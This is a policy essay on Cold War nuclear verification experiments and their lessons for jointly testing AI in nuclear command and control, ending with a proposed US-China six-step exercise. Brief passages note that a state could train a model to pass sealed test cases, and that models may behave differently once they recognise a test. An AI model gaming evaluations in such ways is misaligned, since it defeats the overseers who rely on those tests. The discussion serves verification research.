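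Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was mostly political, and that American officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the faults of seismic monitoring to delay one. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organisation that was helping to show that such a ban could be monitored, so he was not neutral. But an office of the US Congress concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Seismic measurement is also easy to improve by combining independent methods. If one method is accurate to within a factor *K*, then *Z* independent methods together are accurate to within about *K*^(1/√*Z*), so three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to within a factor of 2, together give a factor of about 1.5.

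The two governments could probably have settled the technical question without any explosions. The treaty's original protocol provided for an exchange of yield data to calibrate the seismic method, but the exchange was delayed for twelve years because neither government had ratified the treaty. Still, officials who distrusted the other side's data had little reason to accept a calibration based on it. The joint experiment gave them measurements made by their own people.

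### A warhead on a cruiser

Negotiators working on a US-Soviet treaty to reduce long-range weapons also disagreed about nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Critics of a ban said that nobody could verify one, and the US Navy would not confirm or deny which ships carried nuclear weapons. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to run joint experiments on the problem, but then took no action.

Scientists outside the US government went ahead with an experiment to detect a real warhead on the cruiser Slava, anchored off Yalta in the Black Sea. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, arranged it with Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. The two had worked together since 1986 on seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Cochran wrote at the time that the US government opposed the experiment. The Soviet weapon designer Yuli Khariton also objected strenuously, but Gorbachev reportedly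 overruled him.

On 5 July 1989 a five-member American team and more than two dozen Soviet scientists tried seven detection systems on and around the ship. One nuclear-armed missile remained in its launch tube. Three American congressmen, several reporters and the KGB watched. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, gives these results:

| Detection system | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
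| American high-resolution gamma-ray detector | About 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified the warhead |
| Soviet neutron detectors in two helicopters | Flew past the ship | Detected the warhead from about 70 m |
| Three Soviet portable gamma-ray detectors | Not given | Lower resolution; added nothing to the American data |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a truck | On a vessel alongside | Detected the ship's steel but not the warhead |
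| Soviet "gamma-ray telescope" on a truck | On shore | Did not detect the warhead |

The experiment settled an argument among Soviet scientists, one of whom had claimed that detectors could find a warhead from kilometres away. It also confirmed calculations by a joint group of American and Soviet scientists that put the range at tens of metres. However, the test was easy because the launcher was unshielded and stood above the deck. The scientists agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead almost impossible to find with detectors of this kind, which record only the radiation a warhead gives off by itself.

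The Soviet hosts protected the warhead's design mainly by limiting the measurement time. Cochran learned only the evening before that the Americans would have ten minutes, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. The Americans collected data for about 24 minutes by adding set-up and calibration periods before the official count. They concluded that such a short measurement could not reveal sensitive design information.

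The Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had started from a library of American designs and looked for the parameters that best fitted the Soviet data. Cochran heard that they had worked out the warhead's general type, a disclosure he considers harmless. Even if he is right, the data revealed more to warhead designers than the scientists who collected it had expected.

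Cochran told General Colin Powell, the highest-ranking American military officer, that the Soviets would probably take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships if the Americans did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989, partly because there was no effective way to verify the removal. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw these weapons from its ships, and Gorbachev made a similar announcement within days.

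Cochran believes that a public demonstration influences politicians far more than a report. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it, because both withdrawals went ahead without a treaty or joint inspections. By then the end of the Cold War had probably changed what each side was willing to do without verification. The Slava, later renamed Moskva, now lies at the bottom of the Black Sea, according to Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), an article on whether anyone could detect a warhead inside a satellite.

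### The millennium watch in Colorado

The closest precedent for joint work on a shared software risk is the US-Russian Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Officials in both countries said this could not launch a missile, but they were more worried that a faulty warning system might report a false attack. In 1995, Russian radars had shown a Norwegian research rocket as a possible American missile, even without such a fault.

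Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to create a permanent joint warning centre in Russia, but it would not be ready in time for the year 2000 computer date change. The United States therefore proposed a temporary centre in Colorado Springs, according to *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center* (Garamone, 1999). Talks broke down in the spring of 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia. The two countries' defence ministers did not sign a joint statement until September, less than four months before the date change.

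Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes how the $4.5 million centre worked. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. They sat in one room and watched data from NORAD. If they saw signs of a launch, they were to consult one another and tell Moscow over a secure telephone line. They shared seven facts about a launch:

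- the time of lift-off
- the starting point
- the direction
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of booster
- the number of missiles

The officers were watching only for missiles with a range of 500 kilometres or more, but they also detected three shorter-range Russian Scuds fired at Chechnya just before the new year.

Russia refused to contribute electronic data from its own warning system, although its officers could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts thought the Russians did not want the Americans to learn how far the system had decayed. Neither side examined the other's software. This mattered because the Russian defence ministry had reportedly run out of time to certify its systems and gone straight to operational tests, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, United States Reach Agreement on Missile Early Warning Center*. Russia seems to have skipped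 part of its testing of ordinary software, and players in the 2023 BOUNDAR(ies) exercise worried that a rival in a hurry might skip testing its AI.

Peter Verga, the Pentagon official responsible, told reporters that the centre had not had to process any relevant incidents and that it had helped relations with the Russian military (Federation of American Scientists' *January 2000 News* (2000) has the transcript). No false alarm tested the centre, so its record doesn't show whether it would have worked. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, credited the uneventful night to systematic checks and repairs beforehand. The National Academies add that many people later dismissed the problem as a non-event or even a hoax, which probably discouraged research into what had gone right.

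Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed an agreement in June 2000 to create a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where each side would share launch information from its own warning systems. The centre would also store advance notices of missile and space launches. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, estimated that the two warning systems together would perform 20 to 70 per cent better than either alone, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reported that the governments could not agree on how to share the costs or who would be liable for accidents. The centre seems never to have opened.

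### An instrument that answers yes or no

Britain and Norway, which had no dispute with each other, worked together to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help to verify disarmament. According to Hoibraten (2011), this was the first such work between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire a nuclear weapon and forbids Norway to seek such help, so Norwegian inspectors could not simply look inside a British warhead.

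Britain and Norway began in 2007, with each playing the other's role. Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, a non-nuclear state that sent inspectors. In December 2008 the two teams negotiated what the inspectors could see and visited a mock-up of a dismantlement plant in Norway. In June 2009 the inspectors returned to follow the dismantlement of one imaginary warhead. They worked under managed access, which means the hosts controlled where they went and what they saw. In 2010 Britain became the host, and the teams studied how the host's safety and security rules affect an inspection.

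The inspectors needed to know that a closed container held what the hosts said it did. A radiation detector can show this, but its full reading may also reveal secrets, as Livermore's work on the Black Sea data had shown. Britain and Norway therefore built an information barrier, equipment that takes the detector's reading, compares it with a criterion both sides have agreed on, and displays only whether the object meets it. The teams tried out two prototypes in June 2009, in what UK-Norway Initiative (2010) calls the first field test of the technology.

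Both sides need to trust the barrier itself. The hosts worry that it could secretly store the full reading, and the inspectors worry that it could show "yes" whatever is in the box. Joint design helps with both worries because each side's engineers know what every part is for, but it doesn't prove that the device matches the design. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a mismatch by asking for several identical copies, choosing one at random for the measurement and taking another apart.

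Participants could also lose confidence in verification even when its procedures worked. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the United States and Britain played two fictional nuclear states, Tachonia and Avalonia. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the participants' confidence in the verification was easily disrupted. The United States and Britain are close allies, so real rivals would probably lose confidence sooner.

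### What came of the experiments

Of these experiments, only the 1988 nuclear test explosions led directly to a treaty in force. Negotiators needed the results for a particular decision, and the American and Soviet governments both took part, each hosting a test and taking measurements. At the joint centre in Colorado, the Americans supplied all the electronic data, and the centre was no longer needed once the risk of Y2K computer failures had passed in January 2000. The scientists in the Black Sea experiment had no mandate to negotiate.

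The 1988 work also did the most to build personal relations. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, told an American colleague that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that being able to put faces to them now made a big difference. He later became Russia's minister of atomic energy and supported joint work between the weapons laboratories, including a programme to protect nuclear material in Russia that grew from $2 million to $45 million and from one Russian institute to eight by 1996. Both Mikhailov and a senior Soviet colleague considered the personal contact more important than the measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

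These relationships lasted for more than two decades but did not survive the breakdown in relations between the governments. Russia suspended an agreement on scientific cooperation in 2016, and *Back to the Future* (Mayhew, 2021) reports that the laboratories had almost stopped working together. It also describes a plan by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, pursued from 1996 to 2002, to place surplus weapons material under inspection without revealing secrets. The project failed because American and Russian scientists did not demonstrate suitable equipment until 2010, long after political support had gone.

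Mayhew concludes that technical work should start before politicians want an agreement. The best example is the work of Britain and Norway, which continued through wider partnerships that included the United States. However, inspectors have not yet had a disarmament agreement to apply it to.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground even if the state responsible wants to keep it secret, and the plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons. A computer gives off no comparable signal of whether a warning model is reliable. Other states can find out only by running the model, and its owner controls access to it. Explosive yield is also a single number with an agreed limit. For a warning model, the parties would first have to agree which errors to count, and they would need separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms.

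The dispute over seismic waves is still a useful guide for testing warning software. The American formula for estimating the yield of nuclear tests was accurate in Nevada but wrong in Kazakhstan because the rock was different. Similarly, a test based on American satellite data could give misleading results for a Russian model that uses different sensors and monitors different launch sites. In 1988, the two countries addressed the seismic problem by measuring explosions at both sites with both sides' instruments. For software, each side could build a set of test cases and run both sets on its own model, which would reveal whether a model performed well only on its owner's cases.

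A bigger difference is that software can change after an inspection. Rebuilding a dismantled warhead takes a factory, but an engineer can replace a model in minutes. Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, but this helps only if they can later confirm which file the warning centre is running. Even an unchanged model may behave differently when a new satellite supplies its data or someone rewrites its instructions, and a new crew may learn to ignore it. An inspection result would therefore be valid only for a particular combination of software, data and people, and for a limited time.

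An information barrier could work for software in principle. The inspecting state supplies sealed test cases, the host runs them on its model inside a closed facility, and a jointly built device reports only whether the model passed. The NNSA and Anthropic tested their classifier in a similar way, but both wanted it to succeed. A rival state might save the test cases and train the model to pass them, or submit a better model than the one it uses.

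A series of yes-or-no answers about a model also reveals more than a single measurement of a container. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so twenty well-chosen answers can distinguish about a million. A test for rare errors needs thousands of runs, and an attacker who saw the result of each run would learn exactly which inputs cause errors. The device should therefore give one answer for all the runs together. Livermore's analysis is a reason for caution even then, because a state that has built similar models may learn more from a result than the host expects.

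The year 2000 computer problem was much easier to guard against than AI errors in one respect. Everyone knew what caused the fault and the minute it would appear, so engineers could search for it beforehand and the officers could end their joint watch after two weeks. A joint watch for AI errors would have to be permanent, because nobody knows when or how an AI model will misread a sensor. The attempt to make the earlier watch permanent failed over costs and liability.

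The Colorado centre also suits AI better than any of the inspections do because its officers compared the warning systems' output and never needed to open the software. The comparison would still work if an engineer had changed the software the day before. If a Russian model mistook a meteor for a missile, a Russian officer looking at American data could tell Moscow that the American system had detected no missile. This protects against errors that only one side makes, but it would fail if both sides' models made the same mistake.

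Moscow would also have to believe the data. If the United States were attacking, it would deny having launched anything and could feed false data to the shared screens. The data would therefore reassure Moscow most about accidents in calm periods and launches by other countries, and least when Russia had most reason to fear an attack. Russian officers in the room could notice if their hosts behaved strangely, provided they had not already left. In 1999 the bombing of Serbia stopped the talks for months, even though neither side was threatening the other with nuclear weapons.

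## Talks on AI among nuclear-armed states, and how they could hold a joint exercise

A joint exercise on AI would need some backing from rival governments, as the warning centre in Colorado did. By December 2026 most of the large nuclear powers had promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China and the United States had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. No rival governments are publicly known to have agreed to test anything together.

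### Promises of human control

At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2022, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who made that decision alone, but relied on software's assessment of the situation, would satisfy the 2024 statement but might not satisfy the 2022 promise, depending on what "informing" covers.

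These statements seem to leave Russia as the only P5 member without a comparable declaration. The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by a large majority, but the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. They probably did so because nuclear-armed states don't want other countries to set terms for their command systems. The United States had promised three years earlier not to let machines launch nuclear weapons, so its vote doesn't mean that it wants them to.

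The newest promise is broader and vaguer. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An officer who approves a target that software chose a few seconds earlier is involved, but may control very little. This is an American account of the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

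The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must now turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A joint exercise would be a good way to find out which safeguards the parties have in mind.

### The Washington summit and the alert channel

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the most concrete agreement so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which match almost word for word. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, planned the next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the same points.

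The White House's text calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using Trump's new name for AI, while the text from China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The word itself is unimportant, but the difference shows that two governments can announce the same agreement and still disagree about its terms.

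Accounts of the talks themselves differ more. A few hours beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, he told Xi that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes both and notes that the White House had not published an account of the meeting by the following morning. The dialogue and the channel are the safest items to treat as agreed, because both governments put them in writing.

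China also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more for nuclear weapons than the AI channel does. Bessent has described the AI channel as a way to warn promptly of serious incidents involving a country's models, which seems to mean incidents such as a chatbot or an agent going wrong. If software in a warning centre mistook a satellite for a missile, it isn't obvious which channel an officer should use.

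On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) and other outlets reported. This is probably the closest an official of either country has come to proposing shared test methods. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel, or what would happen afterwards.

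The Shenzhen meeting did not publicly settle these questions. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Neither government seems to have published an account of a dialogue session in November, so it is unclear whether officials shared testing practices. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

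### The P5 in New York

The P5 have held informal talks on nuclear doctrine since 2010, between either deputy ministers or technical experts. The latest round took place in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to anonymous diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). None of the five governments has described what they discussed.

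France chairs the group this year. In April its foreign minister listed the subjects France would raise: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to making material for nuclear weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and talks on strategic stability. The list doesn't mention AI, though it could come up under strategic risks or strategic stability.

A dispute about nuclear testing makes joint technical work harder. The United States accuses China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of about ten tons of TNT. In May the three Western members of the P5 proposed talks on better monitoring of tests, and in October CNN reported that China had suggested mutual visits to weapons laboratories. Two days later, an American official repeated the charge against China at a public event in New York and also accused Russia of past secret tests. Diplomats described the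 presentation as "confrontational". The next day, senior Chinese officials denied the CNN report to the Arms Control Association.

In an exercise on AI, these same governments would be asked to admit to each other that their systems could fail. A Chinese or Russian official who agreed to that would have some reason to expect American officials to include the admission in a later presentation.

### What experts from all five countries found

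No players from China or Russia took part in the Washington exercises, but experts from both countries joined a European study. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes the project, which the European Leadership Network ran with US State Department funding. The network first commissioned surveys of Chinese, French, Russian and British writing on military AI, which their authors presented at a workshop. A second workshop brought together experts from those four countries and the United States, including military practitioners and people from companies, for two tabletop exercises.

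In these exercises, the players believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools. This premise is useful because real governments will probably have to act on such beliefs without being able to confirm them. Many players went back to traditional systems for early warning and data analysis, partly because the AI gave them more information than they could use. Players also seemed more willing to accept the AI's advice when it matched what they already wanted to do. For example, a leader who leaned towards escalation would be persuaded by a recommendation to escalate, while a reluctant one would ignore it.

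The second result suggests that the same person may trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others, depending on what the software recommends. The study also reports that younger players were more inclined to trust the AI, but it gives no numbers, and a handful of players in two games can't establish a difference between generations. The published observations don't separate the players by country either, though that comparison would be the most useful result from the only exercise of this kind with all five states.

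The surveys are more informative about national differences. Saltini combined them with American documents in a table of five areas where AI could help nuclear forces: early warning, intelligence and surveillance, decision support, targeting, and communications. The number of entries based on official sources roughly indicates how openly each government discusses the subject.

| Country | Areas with an official source | An example from the table |
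|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 of 5 | Officials want advanced decision-support technology in nuclear command |
| France | 5 of 5 | Officials see a use for AI in evaluating courses of action |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 5 | Officials see a use for AI in planning |
| China | 3 of 5 | Officials name command and decision-making as a major area for military AI |
| Russia | 0 of 5 | Experts mention semi-automatic transmission of launch orders |

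The count is limited because the table isn't exhaustive and an official who praises AI for military planning may not mean nuclear planning. But the Russian row stands out because no official source confirms or corrects what the experts say. Russian experts say AI is already used to guard sites and patrol routes and to support routine decisions, and they see a role for it in planning retaliation.

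Chinese analysts were cautious because they thought AI was too immature to support nuclear decisions, and they worried about tampered data and shorter decision times. They also feared that a country with AI in its nuclear command could gain an edge that endangers other countries' ability to retaliate, and so be tempted to strike first. China's official position, which follows from this last concern, is that nuclear-weapon states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's strategic forces. The United States has a much larger arsenal than China and would probably give up more under such a rule. In 2026, Xi told Trump in more general terms that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should prevent its misuse together.

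Saltini found that all five countries support keeping humans "in the loop", but that it was unclear how far they agree on what this means. Workshop participants also reported general confusion among policymakers about what AI is.

### Scoring the risk of a system

The study's main proposal is a moratorium on putting high-risk AI into nuclear command, with a scoring system to decide which AI counts as high-risk. The score would account for the type of model, what the system does, and how much autonomy it has. An opaque model would do limited damage if it failed while picking the best route for a message, but it could do enormous damage if it failed while advising a leader on whether to retaliate.

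How officials combine the scores would matter a great deal, because adding or multiplying them can give the same result for systems with very different consequences. Suppose they rate each of the three factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A language model that drafts strike options for a president, who then decides, might score 3 for opacity, 3 for consequences and 1 for autonomy. A similar model that reroutes routine messages without asking anyone might score 3, 1 and 3. Adding the ratings gives 7 for both models, and multiplying them gives 9. A better rule would put any opaque system with the highest rating for consequences under the moratorium, whatever its autonomy.

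Rivals would also need to agree on the ratings, and each would be tempted to score its own systems leniently. The method is therefore probably more useful at first for invented systems, which no state would have a reason to favor.

### American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts have met for years in Track 2 talks, which don't include officials. (Track 1 talks are between officials only, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups.) One long-running dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has produced a glossary of AI terms. This is modest work, but the quarrel over "super intelligence" suggests that it isn't trivial.

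At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, American specialists considered what the new official dialogue could achieve. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the state-owned Chinese newspaper China Daily, reports their suggestions. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", which would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand from there. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without imposing binding limits on either side. His examples included how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test.

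James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, rejected arms control as a framework for now because the two countries perceive the risk differently and lack data to negotiate with. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. His reasons are good ones for not starting with a treaty, but they also favor a joint exercise, which would show where the perceptions differ and produce some data.

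### An exercise in six steps

The following sequence combines ideas from published work with new suggestions. No government or institute seems to have proposed it as a whole.

| Step | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on terms | Published: the Brookings and Tsinghua glossary |
| 2. Write a crisis between invented states | Published: the IST exercise |
| 3. List failure modes separately, then compare | New suggestion |
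| 4. Test one open model on public data | Partly published: Sheehan proposes technical exchanges; the joint test is new |
| 5. Hold national reviews in parallel and exchange only methods and classes of failure | Partly published: the Nuclear Threat Initiative promotes the reviews; the limits on the exchange are new |
| 6. Agree how to report incidents | Partly published: the US-China channel; its use for nuclear warning is new |

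China and the United States would be the natural pair to start with, since they already have a dialogue that could authorise the work. Track 1.5 talks, which bring together officials and outside experts, would probably suit it best. Chan thinks official approval matters a lot on the Chinese side, but serving officers would find it hard to speak freely about failures. Saltini similarly recommends that officials discuss keeping humans in control, and that outside experts discuss how to assure that control technically.

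The two teams should check that they agree on terms by applying them to cases, because a list of definitions can hide disagreement. Each team could receive twenty short descriptions of invented systems and mark those in which a human is in control. In one, software recommends a higher alert and an officer has thirty seconds to cancel it. If the Americans mark this case and the Chinese don't, the teams have found a case that their leaders' promises don't settle.

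This step would disclose very little, although a team that refuses to classify a particular case might hint that its country owns something similar. Diplomats would probably object, because vague wording often makes an agreement possible. But China led the P5's earlier work on a glossary of nuclear terms, so it at least has no general objection to the method.

**The scenario should be a crisis between invented states.** Each side would draft half of it, and each team would play both countries in turn, much as Britain and Norway swapped roles. The organisers should supply the invented countries' command procedures. If the players had to make them up, they would draw on what they know, and an observer could learn something about their own country's real procedures.

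A useful variation, suggested by the European exercises, would give two groups the same crisis but tell only one that the opponent uses AI in its warning system. A difference in how the groups act would show the effect of that belief alone, though measuring the effect would take many groups.

The content of the scenario would be harder to agree on than the format. China worries about whether it could still retaliate after an attack, so it would probably want the scenario to include a tool that hunts for mobile missiles, which the American military would be reluctant to discuss. The Americans might prefer a scenario about false alarms, but that would leave out what China fears most. A fair scenario would need to include both the missile-hunting tool and a false alarm.

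After the crisis, each team would list every way it thinks the systems could fail, without seeing the other team's list. Comparing the lists would show which risks both sides recognise and which only one does. The overlap would also allow a rough estimate of how many risks both have missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

Suppose one team lists *a* failure modes, the other lists *b*, and *c* appear on both lists. The estimated total is

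*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *c*

If the first team lists 20, the second lists 15 and 10 appear on both lists, then *N* is 30. The second team found half of what the first team found, so its 15 are probably about half of the total. The two lists together contain 25 different entries, which leaves about 5 that neither team listed.

The formula assumes that the teams think independently and that every failure is equally easy to spot, and neither will be quite true. If both teams have read the same American studies, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If a team withholds some entries, the overlap will shrink and the estimate will rise. The number therefore deserves little weight, but even a crude estimate is better than assuming that a jointly signed list is complete. CNA could have made such an estimate from its two workshops if it had kept their lists separate.

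A list can also reveal sensitive information. An unusually precise entry, such as a fault that appears only when one type of sensor restarts, would suggest that somebody has seen it happen. Security officials on both sides would want to read the lists first and would probably remove the best entries. The teams could reduce this problem by describing each mechanism in general terms and tying it to the invented states' equipment.

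**Two states could test one open model on public data.** Each side would download the same open-weight model and check that its copy is identical. The teams would write 200 short crisis reports between them, based on published accounts of past false alarms and on public satellite images. Half the reports would include a reason for doubt, such as a radar that detected nothing. The model would summarise all 200, and each team would separately mark the summaries it considered dangerously misleading.

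The most interesting result would be how far the teams agree. If each marks 30 summaries and 20 are the same, they have marked 40 different summaries and agree on half. Discussing the other 20 would show whether one team misread a summary or whether the two sides have different ideas of what a commander needs to know. The model's error rate would matter less, since neither military would necessarily use this model.

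This step reveals nothing directly about anyone's nuclear forces, but it could teach both sides how to mislead a model, and some militaries may build tools on similar models. The strongest objections might come from officials who handle technology policy. Bessent calls some Chinese models "dangerous" and says American laboratories need to keep their lead, so his colleagues might see joint testing as help for a competitor. Chinese developers might not want Americans to publicise the faults of a Chinese model. Testing one open model from each country would make the exercise fairer.

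**Two governments could hold national reviews in parallel.** Each would review its own systems in secret, as the United States has done twice. On an agreed day, they would exchange short documents describing how the reviewers tested AI and which general classes of failure they found. An entry might be "summaries omitted uncertainty", with no rate, location or system name. The exchange would be simultaneous so that neither government could trim its list to match the other's.

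If both governments report the same classes of weakness, they learn that they share a problem but not where it is. The exchange could still help an attacker, who would know what kind of weakness to look for. A government could also easily fake its list by copying it from the joint exercise and skipping the review, and its rival would have no way to tell. Almost every nuclear establishment would resist the exchange, including the American one, which has kept its last review secret. This step therefore belongs late in the sequence, and the earlier ones would be worth doing even if it never happened.

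**States should agree how to report incidents.** The US-China channel has no public threshold for alerting the other side. For nuclear warning, a sensible threshold would be any software fault that causes a visible change in the forces. If a false alarm sends bombers to their runways, the other side may see them, so admitting the fault discloses less than it would if nothing had moved. It also explains why the bombers moved, which is what the other side most needs to understand.

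At the end of the scenario, one team could draft a notice that its alert was a mistake, and the other could decide whether to believe it. Military officers would object that such a notice reveals a weakness and that an attacker could send one to buy time. The second objection is serious, so a notice would help only if other evidence supported it, such as bombers visibly returning to their shelters.

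The plan's obvious weakness is that it leaves out Russia. The P5 process includes Russia but meets seldom, at a level that many experts consider too low, and an exercise that had to wait for all five governments to agree to take part would probably never start. The organisers of a Chinese and American exercise could instead publish its terms and scenario for Russian experts to criticise, or run it again with a Russian team.

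### Commercial models and the case for ambiguity

Each step of the exercise requires governments to be open about something. If Perry World House is right, AI's commercial origins should make that easier. Perry World House also addresses the worry that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. It argues that agreements need to keep pace only with how quickly militaries can absorb the technology, and militaries are slow, so an agreement could stay relevant for years.

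The events of 2026 give the argument some support. A senior American official named only one testing subject for the dialogue with China, the evaluation of advanced models before release, which is largely a matter for companies. The P5, who talk about nuclear forces, have not published what they discussed. But governments may have found AI testing easier to raise because it had no explicit link to nuclear weapons. They could stop being open about it once someone asks how the same tests apply to a warning centre.

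The argument about slow adoption is convincing for certified nuclear equipment but less convincing for the ordinary office software around it, since an analyst can start using a new chatbot as soon as it is available.

The US and Chinese governments see leading AI companies as a source of national power. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that this makes it very difficult for the two governments to take aggressive action together, even though both want to avoid a catastrophe. Even if a company's test methods are public, the company and its government have reasons to keep the most revealing results to themselves.

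A nuclear state benefits from keeping its use of AI ambiguous. If an attacker doesn't know whether AI helps to run the state's command system, it can't plan to poison the data or count on the system failing. Concealment helps most when a state has a smaller arsenal, because it depends on an attacker's doubts about being able to destroy all its weapons. Perry World House acknowledges that governments also like to keep their options open while a technology is new. A government that renounces a use of AI today may regret it if a rival finds that the use works.

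The drawback of this ambiguity is that rivals guess at what they don't know. Saltini warns that the fear of falling behind could push states to adopt systems before verifying that they are reliable. If two governments each wrongly believe that the other has automated its warning system, both may hurry to automate their own.

A government can still discuss some subjects while keeping others secret. In the first four steps it would discuss terms, invented systems and test methods, not its own forces, so preserving ambiguity is a weak reason to refuse them. It is a much stronger reason to refuse to exchange the results of national reviews, and stronger still for refusing to let a rival test a system in use. A government that wants its opponents to fear an automated response has a reason to resist even the first step, because it would have to say whether a human could stop such a response.

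## What these exercises reveal about an adversary

A government that joined such an exercise would want to learn how its rival would build, trust and use AI in a nuclear crisis, as well as how AI systems fail. Claims about the rival come in three kinds. Claims about capability concern what an adversary could do, such as whether China could build software that finds American submarines. Claims about shared failure modes concern what could go wrong for anyone, such as officers who stop checking a warning tool because it has been right for years. Claims about intention concern what a particular adversary would choose, such as whether Xi Jinping would put missiles on alert because software had reported a launch.

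The evidence so far is strongest on shared failure modes and weakest on intention, mostly because of whom the organisers and researchers could observe.

| Method | Whose behaviour it observed | What it supports about an adversary | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises and workshops in Washington | American officials, engineers and scholars | Failures that any command system might share | How a foreign leader would weigh the same advice |
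| Five-country exercises in Europe | Experts from all the P5 states | National worries and terms | What their governments would do |
| Nuclear games and tests with language models | American, European and Chinese models | What advice a rival might get from the same model | Which model and instructions the rival uses, and whether its leader would listen |
| Experiments on trust in AI | Mostly members of the public, and American cadets | How people in general react to a machine's advice | How Chinese or Russian warning officers react |
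| Wargame on hacked command systems | 580 players in teams | That a promising cyberattack tempts people to use it | Whether a given state has one or would use it |
| Government testing of Claude | One company's models and classifier | What someone might gain from a similar model | How a rival uses AI in nuclear command |
| National fail-safe reviews | A state's own forces | Where similar systems might be weak | Whether the rival's are weak in the same places |
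| US-Soviet and US-Russian experiments | Both sides' officials, scientists and equipment | What the rival was willing to show | What it would do in a crisis |
| Official talks on AI | Officials speaking for their governments | Which subjects a rival will discuss | Whether its practice matches its words |
| Studies of public documents | Military buyers, engineers and scholars | What a military wants and could probably build | Secret systems and their use in a crisis |

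### Failures that cross borders

The arithmetic of false alarms is the same in Moscow as in Washington, whoever wrote the software. The psychology of trust is probably similar too, though this is less certain. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task is the only one of the experiments known to have included citizens of China and Russia. But they were ordinary adults, and a warning officer's training could change the result.

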